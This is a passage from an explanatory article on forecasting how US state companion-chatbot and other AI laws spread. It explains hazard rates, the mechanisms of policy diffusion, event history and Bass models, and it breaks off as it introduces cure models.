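# Forecasting how AI and algorithm rules spread between jurisdictions and sectors

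## What does it mean for a rule to spread, and what exactly is being forecast?

Political scientists use "policy diffusion" to mean the spread of a rule between governments when one government's decision changes the chance that others will follow. A recent case is state laws on companion chatbots, AI programs that keep up a continuing, human-like relationship with a user. In 2025 California and New York passed laws that require operators to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to address risks such as self-harm. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that fourteen states enacted "companion-chatbot or similar laws" in the first half of 2026. Democrats controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in six of them, and Republicans did in the other eight. Most of the new laws build on the two from 2025. Anyone forecasting at the end of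 2025 how many states would follow had to define the question first, because it has several correct answers depending on the definitions used.

### Adoption, risk set and hazard rate

A jurisdiction is any government or regulator that can adopt a rule, such as a state, country, city, or insurance department. Adoption occurs on the date the jurisdiction enacts or issues the rule. Introducing a bill does not count. The risk set is the group of jurisdictions that could adopt the rule but have not yet done so. The hazard rate is the share of the risk set that adopts the rule in a given period, usually a year.

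Suppose 10 of 50 states adopt a rule in its first year and 4 more adopt it in the second. The hazard rate is the share of states still without the rule (the risk set) that adopt it in a given year. It is 10 out of 50, or 20 percent, in year one and 4 out of 40, or 10 percent, in year two. Dividing the second year's 4 adoptions by all 50 states would give 8 percent, which is too low because 10 of those states had already adopted the rule. A state's chance of still lacking the rule after two years is the product of its chances of not adopting in each year, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which matches the 36 states out of 50 that lack it. If the hazard rate stays at 10 percent, the forecast for year three is 3.6 new adoptions.

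*Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy* (Matthews and Boehmke, 2026), a review of 25 years of political science research on the American states, describes the usual data set as a list of state-years, each marked one if the state adopted the policy that year and zero if it did not. For a single policy, the list can contain hundreds of zeros and only two or three dozen ones, which is little data for estimating anything.

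Real risk sets are also smaller than they look, because a legislature can't pass a law when it is not in session. Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years and did not meet in 2026, as a lawyer explains in Troutman Pepper Locke's *AI State Regulatory Frontiers* (2026), and about 20 of the other 46 legislatures had already closed by the spring. Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) lists ten states that had joined California and New York by 1 September. Ten adoptions among the 48 states that did not yet have such a law is a hazard rate of 21 percent, or 23 percent without the four that did not meet. The difference is small here, but a forecast for 2027 has to count those four states again because their regular sessions resume that year.

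A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The choice of class can matter more than any later refinement. Brennen counts more than 100 companion-chatbot bills in 2026 and 14 enactments, so a bill picked at random had a less than 14 percent chance of being enacted, while a state picked at random had a 28 percent chance of enacting one. The way a reference class is selected can also determine the base rate in advance. Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, analysed 81 policies that had spread across the American states, and included only policies that at least ten states had adopted. Most earlier researchers had required twenty. Because every policy in that collection reached ten states, it can't be used to estimate how often new rules do.

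### Four reasons to follow another government

Most of the literature uses four mechanisms to explain how policies spread. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested them on three kinds of antismoking rule in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000, and found evidence for all four.

Learning means that officials look at whether a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it if it did. Andrew Karch (2024), writing for the Center for the Study of Federalism, gives the example of state officials who learned from one another, around 2000, how to insure poor children cheaply under a federal programme. Officials may also learn political lessons, as when lawmakers notice that a measure helped colleagues in neighbouring jurisdictions win re-election. Learning is hard to observe, and Shipan and Volden had no good measure of a rule's success in each city. They instead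 used how widely other cities in the same state had already adopted the rule, reasoning that more adopters give officials more to learn from.

Jurisdictions respond to economic competition when a neighbour's rule costs them money, or would. Some states started lotteries because their residents were driving across the border to buy tickets. Competition can also hold a rule back, as when lawmakers decline to regulate an industry that could move.

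A government that imitates focuses on the other government rather than on what its policy achieved. Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after watching someone touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. In their data, smaller cities imitated their nearest larger neighbour, and the effect of imitation faded sooner than the effects of the other mechanisms. States today often imitate states run by the same party. Karch gives the examples of Democratic states on cannabis and Republican states on voter identification.

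Coercion comes mostly from higher levels of government. States raised their drinking ages after the federal government threatened to withhold highway money. A higher level of government can also block a rule. Tobacco companies lobbied for state preemption laws, which barred cities from passing stricter rules than the state's. A presidential order of December 2025 directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws.

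Some researchers leave out coercion and count three mechanisms instead of four. Gilardi (2016) reports consensus on three classes (learning, competition and emulation, another word for imitation), and Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, use the same three. Coercion is arguably different, since states that obey Washington are not responding to one another. The categories also overlap in practice. Shipan and Volden concede that when a city bans smoking in restaurants, its neighbours can both learn from the ban and worry about competition.

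### Similar laws without copying

Governments can also do the same thing at the same time without looking at each other. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (2024) quotes the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up umbrellas because it starts to rain. Boushey borrows a distinction from epidemiology between point-source outbreaks, in which many people fall ill from the same contaminant, and person-to-person outbreaks, in which they infect one another. Mandatory motorcycle helmet laws, which the federal government tied to highway funding in the 1960s, spread in the first way, almost all at once. Boushey estimates that Amber Alerts, the public notices about abducted children, spread in the second.

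Diffusion and independent adoption can leave much the same record. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, built two versions of a mathematical model, one in which governments learn from each other's experiments and one in which they learn only from their own. The two versions give such similar results that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. Matthews and Boehmke found that 30 of the 79 relevant articles in the journal they reviewed included no measure of influence between governments. They class these as studies of adoption rather than diffusion.

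States have had common reasons to pass chatbot laws, whether or not they copied one another. The bills of early 2026 often responded to the same "high-profile incidents", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Legislators in several states heard from parents whose teenage children had killed themselves after talking to companion chatbots (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*, 2026). The presidential order may have been a second common cause. It listed child safety among the subjects on which the federal government should leave state law alone, and Brennen suggests that this helped steer states toward the topic, though it would probably have drawn attention anyway.

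There are also signs of copying. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resembled a law that Oregon's legislature had just passed, and their exemptions for industry were similarly worded. Georgia's Senate had already approved its bill by 6 March, and Nebraska's had been in committee since February, so those legislators were almost certainly not copying Oregon's law after seeing its results. Coordination is the more likely explanation. Google had publicly supported the bills in three of the states, although a spokesman for an industry group it belongs to said he had seen no model bill.

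Idaho and Nebraska are another case in which a rule's wording spread before the state it came from had enacted it. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes Idaho's act as closely following Nebraska's model, yet Idaho passed its act in early April and Nebraska enacted its own on 14 April.

The forecast depends on why states adopt similar rules. If states copy one another, each adoption makes others more likely, and the pace should increase. If they are reacting to the same news, adoption may slow when the news fades, even if many states have already adopted the rule. If they are working from a shared draft, a forecaster would watch how many legislatures its sponsors are working in.

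### Who makes the rules

Statutes create new legal duties and need a majority in each legislative chamber and, normally, a governor's signature. Most of the research concerns them because they are public, dated and easy to count.

Agencies can often act without a legislative vote. One way is to issue a bulletin, a notice that tells companies how the regulator interprets the law it enforces and what it expects from them. State insurance commissioners have spread guidance on insurers' use of AI this way, department by department. A bulletin is quicker to issue and withdraw than a statute, but it usually cannot impose duties that existing law does not support.

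Formal regulations fall between the two. On 11 August 2026 Colorado's attorney general proposed rules, which the law did not require, defining "reasonable measures" in the state's chatbot law, and invited comments until 26 October. Tobey and colleagues expect that regulators and courts elsewhere may consult the final version, because no other state has comparable guidance. If they do, Colorado's interpretation will have spread, but a forecaster who counts only adoptions will miss it.

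Some organizations write model rules, which take effect only where a jurisdiction adopts them. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators work together, drafts model laws and bulletins. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, gives model bills to legislators across the country and helped spread "Stand Your Ground" self-defence laws. The State Innovation Exchange is its liberal counterpart. Publication of a model rule is a reason to raise the forecast probability of adoption, but it does not count as an adoption.

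A national government may copy a foreign law, and it can also push or block the governments beneath it. Countries put that kind of pressure on each other through trade, sanctions and institutions such as the International Monetary Fund.

### Which event, and which rule

A statute passes through several dated stages. A legislator introduces a bill, the chambers pass it, and the governor signs or vetoes it. If signed, it takes effect, and eventually somebody enforces it. The adoption date is normally the date of signature.

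Hawaii's chatbot bill shows that months can separate the stages. The state Senate had passed it by mid-March 2026. In June it was waiting for the governor, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), while Arizona's governor had just vetoed a similar bill that the legislature had approved. By 1 September Hawaii's law was in force. Oregon had enacted its law in March, months before Hawaii, but Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, months after Hawaii's law took effect.

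It is even harder to date when enforcement begins. Oregon's law lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation, while some bills in other states left enforcement to an attorney general who might lack the staff to do it. Lawsuits over chatbots are a poor sign that a law is being used. MLex reported that parents were suing AI companies in several states within days of California's governor signing one of the first of these laws.

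Tying a forecast question to a bill number is risky because a similar rule can pass under a different number. In March, Transformer described Nebraska's LB 1185 as set to die in committee. A month later, Nebraska had enacted a Conversational AI Safety Act as LB 525.

Forecasters also have to define what counts as the same rule, because states that adopt a rule later can and do rewrite it. Connecticut took only the whistleblower protections from the frontier model laws of California and New York, which put safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models. It left out the risk assessments and incident reports. Whoever writes the forecasting question has to decide whether Connecticut "adopted" the rule. Chatbot laws repeatedly raise the same problem, as a few counts show. The first comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

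| What is counted | States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot bill introduced in 2026 | 37 | Future of Privacy Forum |
| A companion-chatbot "or similar" law enacted, January to June 2026 | 14 | Brennen |
| A companion-chatbot law enacted by 1 September 2026 | 12 | Tobey and colleagues |
| The same, with extra duties toward minors | 10 | Tobey and colleagues |
| The same 12, already in force | 3 | Tobey and colleagues |
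| A law on companion or mental-health chatbots | at least 19 | Tobey and colleagues, two lists combined |

The 14 exceed the 12, even though the 12 include California and New York, because Brennen's category is wider. The last row adds states such as Utah and Illinois, which had laws on mental-health chatbots in 2025. Counting laws instead of states changes the result again. New York added another law in October 2026, as reported in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), which raised the number of laws but not the number of states.

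Even specialists' counts need checking. MultiState announced in June that twelve states had enacted companion-chatbot laws in 2026, but its list had only eleven, including California and New York. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists the same eleven but does not put them all in one year. A forecasting question should therefore define its terms precisely enough to be settled without argument, for instance: "On 31 December 2027, in how many US states will a statute be in force that requires companion-chatbot operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to refer suicidal users to crisis help?" It should also specify whose count decides and what happens if that count turns out to be wrong.

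## How far and how fast do US state laws usually spread?

Political scientists have recorded when each state adopted each of hundreds of policies. In those records, a typical policy ends up in a little under half the states, with about twenty years between the first adoption and the last. A law that one state has just passed will probably spread to fewer states, and more slowly, because researchers mostly collected policies that had already spread.

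### The records

*SPID* (Boehmke, Brockway, Desmarais and colleagues, 2020) introduced the largest collection, the State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database, which covers 728 policies and records the year each state first adopted each one. In the first version, policies had between 1 and 50 adopters, with an average of 24 (R Documentation, *policies*). About a quarter of the entries are acts from the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom the states appoint to write model laws. Others include interstate compacts, which are formal agreements that states can join, and certification rules for professions. The database does not show repeals, and it counts a strict law and a weak one the same.

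DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, combined 549 of these policies with 53 that they collected themselves. To cover the high-profile laws that economists study, they searched 11,316 National Bureau of Economic Research working papers for studies of laws that differed between states. They left out Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, D.C., where the records are spotty, and dropped policies last adopted before 1950. They kept only laws on 20 common subjects, such as education, crime and taxes, which removed about 15 percent of the sample in each decade.

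The median policy had 22 adopters out of 48 states among the 549 in the database, and 26 among the 53 from economics papers. The average gap between first and last adoption was about 21 years for the database policies and 20 for those from economics papers. Individual policies vary so much that the median is a poor guide to any one of them. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, found 83 policies in the database that had started to spread in 1964 or later and reached at least 42 states, including 18 that reached all 50.

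### Adopters after ten years

DellaVigna and Kim put the yearly hazard rate, the chance that a state without a law adopts it that year, at about 3 percent from the 1950s through the 1980s and about 5 percent since the 1990s. At a steady 3 percent, a law that began in one state would reach about 13 of the 48 states after ten years, and at 5 percent about 20. Companion-chatbot laws had a hazard rate of 21 percent in the first eight months of 2026, far above either figure, but people noticed these laws because they spread, so they may not be typical.

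The same authors counted how many states had each law by the tenth year after its first adoption.

| States with the law by year ten | First adopted 1950s–70s | First adopted 1980s–90s | First adopted 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 85 (57%) | 90 (54%) | 15 (33%) |
| 11 to 20 | 35 (24%) | 36 (22%) | 17 (37%) |
| 21 to 30 | 15 (10%) | 19 (11%) | 7 (15%) |
| 31 or more | 13 (9%) | 22 (13%) | 7 (15%) |
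| All policies | 148 | 167 | 46 |

A larger share of laws now reaches between 11 and 20 states, and a smaller share stops at ten or fewer. The share that passes 20 rose from 19 percent in the earliest period to 30 percent in the latest, but the latest figure is based on only 46 policies, so the rise could easily be chance. DellaVigna and Kim conclude that the faster spread is among laws that stay below about 20 states. Laws that spread further tend to have support in both parties.

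The records end around 2020, so the last column can't include policies that started much after 2010. DellaVigna and Kim describe the table's policies both as "observed for at least 10 years" and as policies that "span" at least ten years. If "span" means the time from first to last adoption, as it appears to elsewhere in their paper, the table leaves out any law whose last adoption came less than ten years after its first. That would exclude a law that three states passed within a few years and no others copied, as well as one that spread across the country in six years.

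Laws can keep spreading long after their tenth year. New Hampshire started a state lottery in 1964. Five states had one by 1973, 27 by 1986 and 44 by 2013, according to Mallinson and Jansa. A forecaster using the ten-year table in 1974 would have correctly put lotteries in the row for 1 to 10 states, but would have learned little about how far they would eventually spread.

### Who adopts next

DellaVigna and Kim also estimated which states are likely to follow. For each state and each law it lacked, they checked whether the existing adopters were concentrated among the states most similar to it. They measured similarity in four ways: distance; a combination of population, income, urban share and employment in farming and manufacturing; the Republican share of the vote in the last two presidential elections; and party control of the state government.

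The measure of concentration runs from −1 to +1. Suppose 16 states have a law. If 5 of them are among the 15 states nearest Ohio, which is roughly what chance would produce, Ohio's score for distance is 0.01. If 10 of them are, the score is 0.998. A score near −1 means that unusually few of the states nearest Ohio have adopted the law.

They then fitted a logistic model, in which the logarithm of the odds of adoption is the sum of a baseline for each policy in each decade, some characteristics of the state, and the four scores, each multiplied by a coefficient. All four scores have the same scale, so a larger coefficient means a better predictor.

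| Similarity to earlier adopters | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Republican vote share | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control of government | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The last row applies to states with a trifecta, where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers. In states where the parties share power, adoption by other divided states does not predict whether a state will adopt a law.

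A coefficient of 0.64 means that the odds of adoption almost double (e^0.64 is about 1.9) when the score rises from 0 to 1. Suppose a trifecta state has a 5 percent chance of adopting a law this year. If the law has spread mainly among states that the same party controls, the chance rises to about 9 percent. If those states have avoided it, the chance falls to just under 3 percent. The coefficient for distance is 0.42, so the same rise in that score increases the chance from 5 percent to a little over 7. If party control, voting and distance all favor adoption, the chance is about 20 percent, so even then the state will probably not adopt the law in a given year.

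Before 2000, distance and similarity in what voters wanted were the most consistent predictors of which states adopted the same laws. DellaVigna and Kim measured voters' views with two long-running national surveys that ask about policy, and found that states whose voters gave similar answers tended to adopt the same laws in every period. They also used the surveys to test whether party control since 2000 is simply a stand-in for public opinion. When they added voters' views and migration between states to the model, the coefficient for vote share fell from 0.41 to 0.29, while the one for party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55.

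States' decisions to join Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, became more partisan over time. After the federal government began paying states to set it up in 1966, 26 states joined within a year and nearly all within four, and how a state voted made no difference to when it joined. The federal government offered even more generous funding for the expansion of Medicaid from 2014, but states joined almost exactly in order of how Democratic they were, although Republican states had more residents who stood to benefit.

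The coefficients do not distinguish copying from a common cause, such as one lobbyist working in two neighbouring states. DellaVigna and Kim come closer to a causal estimate by studying 118 switches from divided government to full control by one party between 1990 and 2020. In the four years after a switch, the state's chance of adopting a law that leaned towards the new governing party rose by about 2 percentage points relative to a law that leaned the other way. That is a large change against a yearly adoption rate of around 5 percent. Laws without a partisan leaning became no more likely to be adopted, and 141 similar switches between 1950 and 1989 had no such effect. Forecasts for clearly partisan laws should therefore change after state elections.

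DellaVigna and Kim simulated the spread of an imaginary law that California introduces in 2000. Each year, every state without the law adopted it or not at random, based on its estimated chance of adopting, until ten states had the law or 20 years had passed. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with coefficients from the 1990s and 1,000 times with those from the 2010s, keeping everything else about the states the same. With the 1990s coefficients, the law spreads through the West, to Democratic states in the Northeast, and to Florida, which is demographically similar to California. With the 2010s coefficients, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

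The simulation is better at identifying groups of states than individual states. The highest mark on the maps' scale is 25 percent, while choosing the first ten adopters at random would give each state about a 20 percent chance.

### Which states go first

The simulation assumes that California goes first, and in the real data it does so more often than any other state. DellaVigna and Kim measured this by counting how often each state adopted a policy in the first year that any state did. Size and wealth do not explain the ranking. For example, Florida and Texas are in the middle, while Connecticut is near the top. More urban states introduce more new laws, and since 1990 states have been more likely to introduce laws that match how they vote. Mallinson and Jansa, summarising earlier research, describe California and New York as the states whose laws tend to lead many others to adopt them,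 and Florida, Oregon, Texas and Massachusetts as leaders within their own groups of states.

Rankings of how readily states adopt new policies depend on how researchers treat laws that a state has not adopted. The oldest method, introduced by the political scientist Jack Walker in 1969, scores a state one if it was first to adopt a policy and zero if it was last or has not yet adopted it, then averages over policies. Boehmke and Skinner (2012), in *State Policy Innovativeness Revisited*, replaced this score with a rate. They divide the number of policies a state adopts in a year by the number it could have adopted, meaning policies it lacks that at least one other state has. A state that adopts 2 of 40 available policies scores 5 percent.

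This is a hazard rate calculated for a state instead of for a law, and a forecaster can use it to adjust the general figure up or down for a particular state. Boehmke and Skinner acknowledge that the rate is too low when it counts states as potential adopters of policies they will never adopt. They think such cases are rare and suggest excluding them from the calculation. For laws that divide the parties, these cases may be more common now than in 2012.

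### Why some rules spread faster than others

The type of rule may matter as well as the type of state. Earlier work sorted policies into fast and slow, counting a policy as fast if more than half of its adopters acted in the first third of the period. *Building a Better Speed Trap* (Mallinson 2016) shows that this method can count a policy as fast even when few states adopt it. Only 11 states adopted bottle-deposit laws, between 1971 and 2002, but the laws counted as fast because most of the 11 acted early.

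Mallinson replaced the two categories with a continuous measure. He estimated an average time to adoption for each of 172 policies, using a method that also accounts for states that have not adopted, and scaled the results from zero (slowest) to one (fastest). Bottle deposits spread slowest. Assistance for the elderly spread fastest, since all 48 states at the time adopted it within three years of the federal Social Security Act of 1935. On this measure, too, policies have spread faster since the mid-1960s.

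Earlier researchers found that policies spread faster when they get a lot of attention (are "salient") and more slowly when they are technically complex. The proposed explanation is that voters demand action on visible problems, while legislators need experts' help with complicated ones. Mallinson's results only partly support this. Policies on subjects that got more coverage in the *New York Times* spread faster. But when more people told Gallup pollsters that a subject was the country's most important problem, simple policies on it spread more slowly, and there was no clear effect on complex ones.

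Menon and Mallinson (2022) repeated the test on the larger database in *Policy Diffusion Speed* and found that complexity does reduce the effect of salience. The strength of the result varied widely between the collections that make up the database, which suggests that it depends on who chose the policies. Mallinson's study also codes complexity crudely, treating a policy as complex if it belongs to a field such as energy, pollution, health care or taxation, and AI has no obvious place in that list. Forecasters therefore have little reason to move far from the base rate just because a rule is popular or hard to understand.

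Federal money is a firmer reason to expect a law to spread quickly. In Mallinson's estimates, a federal financial incentive cut the average time to adoption by about 40 percent. Related rules may also spread together. Four health insurance rules that first appeared in 1990 spread much faster than the average policy, and 19 of the 47 states that adopted any of them passed all four in the same year. This is only one cluster, but it suggests checking whether a new rule is part of a package.

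### The laws that nobody copied

All these rates come from policies that researchers had some reason to record. Boehmke and Skinner, whose collection became part of the database, found many of their policies by searching for published articles on diffusion, and scholars have little reason to write such articles about a law that stayed in one state.

Another problem with the yearly rates of 3 and 5 percent is that DellaVigna and Kim estimated them only from policies that reached at least five states, and counted years only up to each policy's last adoption. Suppose one state passes a law, one more follows in each of the next 11 years, and then nothing happens for nine years. The hazard rate is 2.4 percent up to the last adoption but 1.4 percent over the whole 20 years. Someone forecasting a new law does not know when the last adoption will be, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

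Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) measured the bias by studying all 43 interstate compacts that are open to the whole country, including those that failed. Twenty had ten or fewer members, and five of these had only one, so they had never technically taken effect. Eight had 41 or more. The median compact had between 11 and 19 members, compared with an average of 29 adopters for 23 policies examined in earlier diffusion studies.

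The researchers then fitted the same statistical model separately to all 43 compacts and to only the 19 that at least 20 states had joined, which is the kind of sample such studies normally use. Among the 19, the influence of neighbouring states looked more than twice as large as in the full set, and the effect of a policy's complexity more than four times as large. The number of states that had already joined mattered almost twice as much in the full set. Support from professional associations seemed to make no difference among the 19, but made adoption more likely in the full set. This last result is relevant to model rules from bodies such as the NAIC, although joining a compact is not quite the same as passing a law.

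The compacts suggest that, if nothing else is known about a new rule, its chance of stopping at ten states or fewer is closer to one half than to the one third in the most recent column of the ten-year table. They also suggest a roughly one-in-nine chance that no second state will adopt it.

The Uniform Law Commission's acts provide another check, because the commission writes them before any state has adopted them. It has drafted more than 300 since 1892. Its *Acts Overview* lists several that are law in almost every state, among them the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales and other business dealings. The Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *Report of the Illinois Delegation to the National Conference of Commissioners* (2024) makes it possible to calculate an adoption rate that includes the failures, at least for one state. Illinois had enacted 126 uniform and model acts, at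 most 42 percent of the total. If Illinois is typical, the average act has reached about 21 states, not far below the average of 24 in the database.

That figure is higher than one would expect from the compacts, but the commission's acts have advantages that most laws lack. Every state has commissioners, some of them legislators, and the commission employs staff to deal with legislatures. Some of its acts have also had more than a century to spread. The two averages are based partly on the same data, because the commission's acts make up about a quarter of the database.

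States are selective even when the Uniform Law Commission drafts laws for them. Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996) found that states mostly adopt the proposals for which a cost-benefit analysis favours having the same law everywhere, although the commission's influence gets some others adopted too. By that reasoning, a rule that companies want to be identical across the country should spread to more states than one that works just as well in a single state.

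The early years of an act can be slow. Colorado and California enacted a uniform act on electronic legal documents in 2012, and Arizona did so in 2016, according to the American Association of Law Libraries' *UELMA Enactments*. An act on sports agents, which the Uniform Law Commission approved in 2015, moved faster. In one later year, according to the commission, legislators introduced it in 11 states and four (36 percent) enacted it, bringing the total to 12. In 2026, 37 states had a chatbot bill, and 14 (38 percent) enacted a companion-chatbot or similar law in the first half of the year. The two counts define their laws differently, and one act in one year is thin evidence, but the similar rates suggest that chatbot laws stand out more for the number of states that took up a bill than for the share of those states that passed one.

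## Which models describe the spread, and how far can early data be trusted?

A hazard rate describes a single year. Forecasting ten years requires a model, meaning a rule for how the rate changes as time passes and more states adopt. The simplest model keeps the rate fixed.

### A constant hazard

If each state has a 5 percent chance of adopting a law each year, its chance of still lacking the law after ten years is 0.95^10, or 60 percent. About 40 percent of states will have the law after ten years, and 64 percent after twenty. The number of new adoptions falls from the start because fewer states are left to adopt. Out of 50 states, an average of 2.5 adopt in the first year and 1.6 in the tenth.

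A model that gives every state the same fixed chance of adopting a law each year gets the average roughly right but badly understates how much laws differ. If one of 48 states passes a law and each of the other 47 has an independent 5 percent chance of following every year, the chance that ten or fewer states will have the law after ten years is below 1 percent. In DellaVigna and Kim's records, ten or fewer states had the law after ten years for a third of the laws first adopted since 2000. The yearly chance of adoption varies between laws, and for a single law it varies between states and years.

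### A separate rate for each state and year

An event history model gives every state its own hazard rate in every year. It is a regression that predicts the ones and zeros in the list of state-years described earlier, which a state leaves once it has adopted:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α + βX + γZ

Here h is a state's hazard rate in a given year, and the left side is the log odds of adoption. α is the baseline, which researchers usually let vary with the number of years since the first adoption. X stands for the state's own characteristics that year, such as its income or which party governs it. Z stands for what other states have done, such as the share of its neighbours that already have the law. β and γ are the coefficients the regression estimates. DellaVigna and Kim's model has this form and fits hundreds of laws in one regression.

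Berry and Berry (1990) brought the method to the study of state policy in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*. They followed 48 states from the first modern lottery in 1964 to 1986. They used a normal curve instead of odds, which rarely makes much practical difference. The model adds up a score for each state-year, and h is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below that score.

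For a state in an election year with poor public finances, average income, an average share of religious fundamentalists and two neighbours that run lotteries, the score is −4.62 (baseline) + 0.79 (election year) + 2.06 (income) + 0.36 (poor finances) − 0.62 (religion) + 0.50 (two neighbours at 0.25 each) = −1.53. A standard normal variable has a 6.3 percent chance of falling below −1.53, and this is the state's hazard rate for that year. The next table shows how the rate changes with the number of neighbours that run lotteries.

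| Neighbours with a lottery | Year after an election, average finances | Election year, average finances | Election year, poor finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 11.0% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 23.4% | 30.0% |

Neighbours have a larger effect on the probability in the right-hand columns because of the shape of the normal curve. Berry and Berry's equation has no interaction term, so each neighbour adds the same 0.25 to the score everywhere. They took the larger effect as support for their theory that outside examples matter more when politicians already have a reason to act, but it would have appeared whether or not the theory was right.

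They also expected a state with one party in full control to pass a lottery more easily, but states with divided governments were more likely to pass one.

The model suits forecasting because it gives the probability that a named state will adopt in a named year. Its inputs have to be known in advance, though. Forecasters know election dates but not how many neighbours will have adopted three years from now, so a longer forecast has to simulate adoptions year by year, as DellaVigna and Kim did with their imaginary Californian law. The model also has to estimate many coefficients from few adoptions. Berry and Berry estimated the effects of seven factors from data in which only about 3 percent of state-years had an adoption.

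### Outside pressure and imitation

The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass devised in 1969 to forecast sales of new products, ignores the differences between states and describes only the total. Boushey applied it to the 81 state policies in the collection described earlier. In its usual form the model is

dN/dt = (a + bN)(M − N)

where N is the number of states that have adopted, dN/dt is the number of new adoptions per year, and M is the number of potential adopters. M − N is therefore the risk set, and a + bN is the hazard rate. The coefficient a measures pressure from outside, such as a federal mandate or a national scandal, which affects every state whether or not others have acted. The coefficient b measures imitation, which grows with the number of adopters.

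Boushey's estimates make sense only if the N in the first bracket is the share of potential adopters that have acted, from 0 to 1, not the number. His average b is about 1, so if N were 10 after ten adoptions, the hazard rate would be around 1,000 percent a year. When N is a share, a is the hazard rate before anyone has adopted, and a + b is the rate when almost everyone has. Both are continuous rates, which can exceed 1. A rate of 1.03 gives a state a 64 percent chance of adopting within a year.

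When b is zero, the model reduces to a constant hazard with a ceiling of M. New adoptions are highest at the beginning, when the risk set is largest, so total adoptions rise immediately and then flatten. When a is small and b is large, total adoptions follow an S-shaped curve, with very few at first because there is nobody to imitate. For example, if 50 states could adopt, a is 0.01 and b is 0.6, the hazard rate with 5 adopters is 0.07, which gives about 3 new adoptions a year. With 25 adopters the rate is 0.31, which gives almost 8 a year. With 45 adopters the rate is 0.55, but only five states are left, so new adoptions fall to fewer than 3 a year.

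Four policies illustrate the range of curves. Motorcycle helmet laws, which spread under federal pressure, have the highest value of a in the collection (0.31), and their curve rises immediately. Amber Alerts (a = 0, b = 3.01) follow a steep S. Charter school laws (a = 0.02, b = 0.63) follow a classic S, and bans on smoking in restaurants (a = 0.01, b = 0.19) follow a long, shallow one.

Boushey also averaged the coefficients by type of policy. The last column of the table below gives the time until half of the eventual adopters have acted, calculated from those averages with the formula ln(2 + b/a) / (a + b), which follows from the Bass equation.

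| Type of policy | Policies | a | b | Years to half of eventual adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81 | 0.02 | 1.03 | 3.8 |
| Federal mandates and grants | 3 | 0.24 | 1.42 | 1.2 |
| Transport safety | 4 | 0.09 | 1.26 | 2.1 |
| Child welfare | 8 | 0.03 | 1.28 | 2.9 |
| Smoking | 3 | 0.007 | 0.35 | 11.2 |
| Professional licensing | 5 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 12.0 |

Boushey's explanation is that child welfare laws are popular and simple, while tobacco companies organized against smoking laws and few voters care about licensing. Chatbot laws resemble child welfare laws because they protect children, and tobacco laws because a wealthy industry lobbies over their wording. A forecaster would expect half of the eventual adopters within three years if chatbot laws spread like child welfare laws, and within eleven if they spread like tobacco laws. The collection is not enough to show which comparison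 is better, because each group contains only a few policies and, apart from the higher a for federal programmes, the differences between groups are not statistically significant at the usual level.

The average for all 81 policies is also too fast to use as a base rate. Values of b run from 0.03 to 4.75, so a few very fast policies pull the average up. Boushey also had to leave out many other policies, mostly those with long gaps between adoptions, because the method failed to produce estimates for them.

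States that pay no attention to each other will also produce an S-shaped adoption curve if public concern about a problem grows steadily, so a high b does not prove imitation either.

The model estimates M along with a and b, so it can be used to forecast how far a law will spread, but the estimates of M can be very imprecise. For bans on smoking in restaurants, Boushey used two decades of data and estimated M at 37 states with a standard error of 12, so a range of two standard errors either side runs from 13 states to more than all 50. For helmet laws, the estimate itself was above 50, at 52.6 states.

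### States that never adopt

Cure models deal with the ceiling directly. Medical statisticians developed them for diseases from which some patients recover for good while others will eventually relapse. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, give the standard form, which for laws becomes

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S₀(t)

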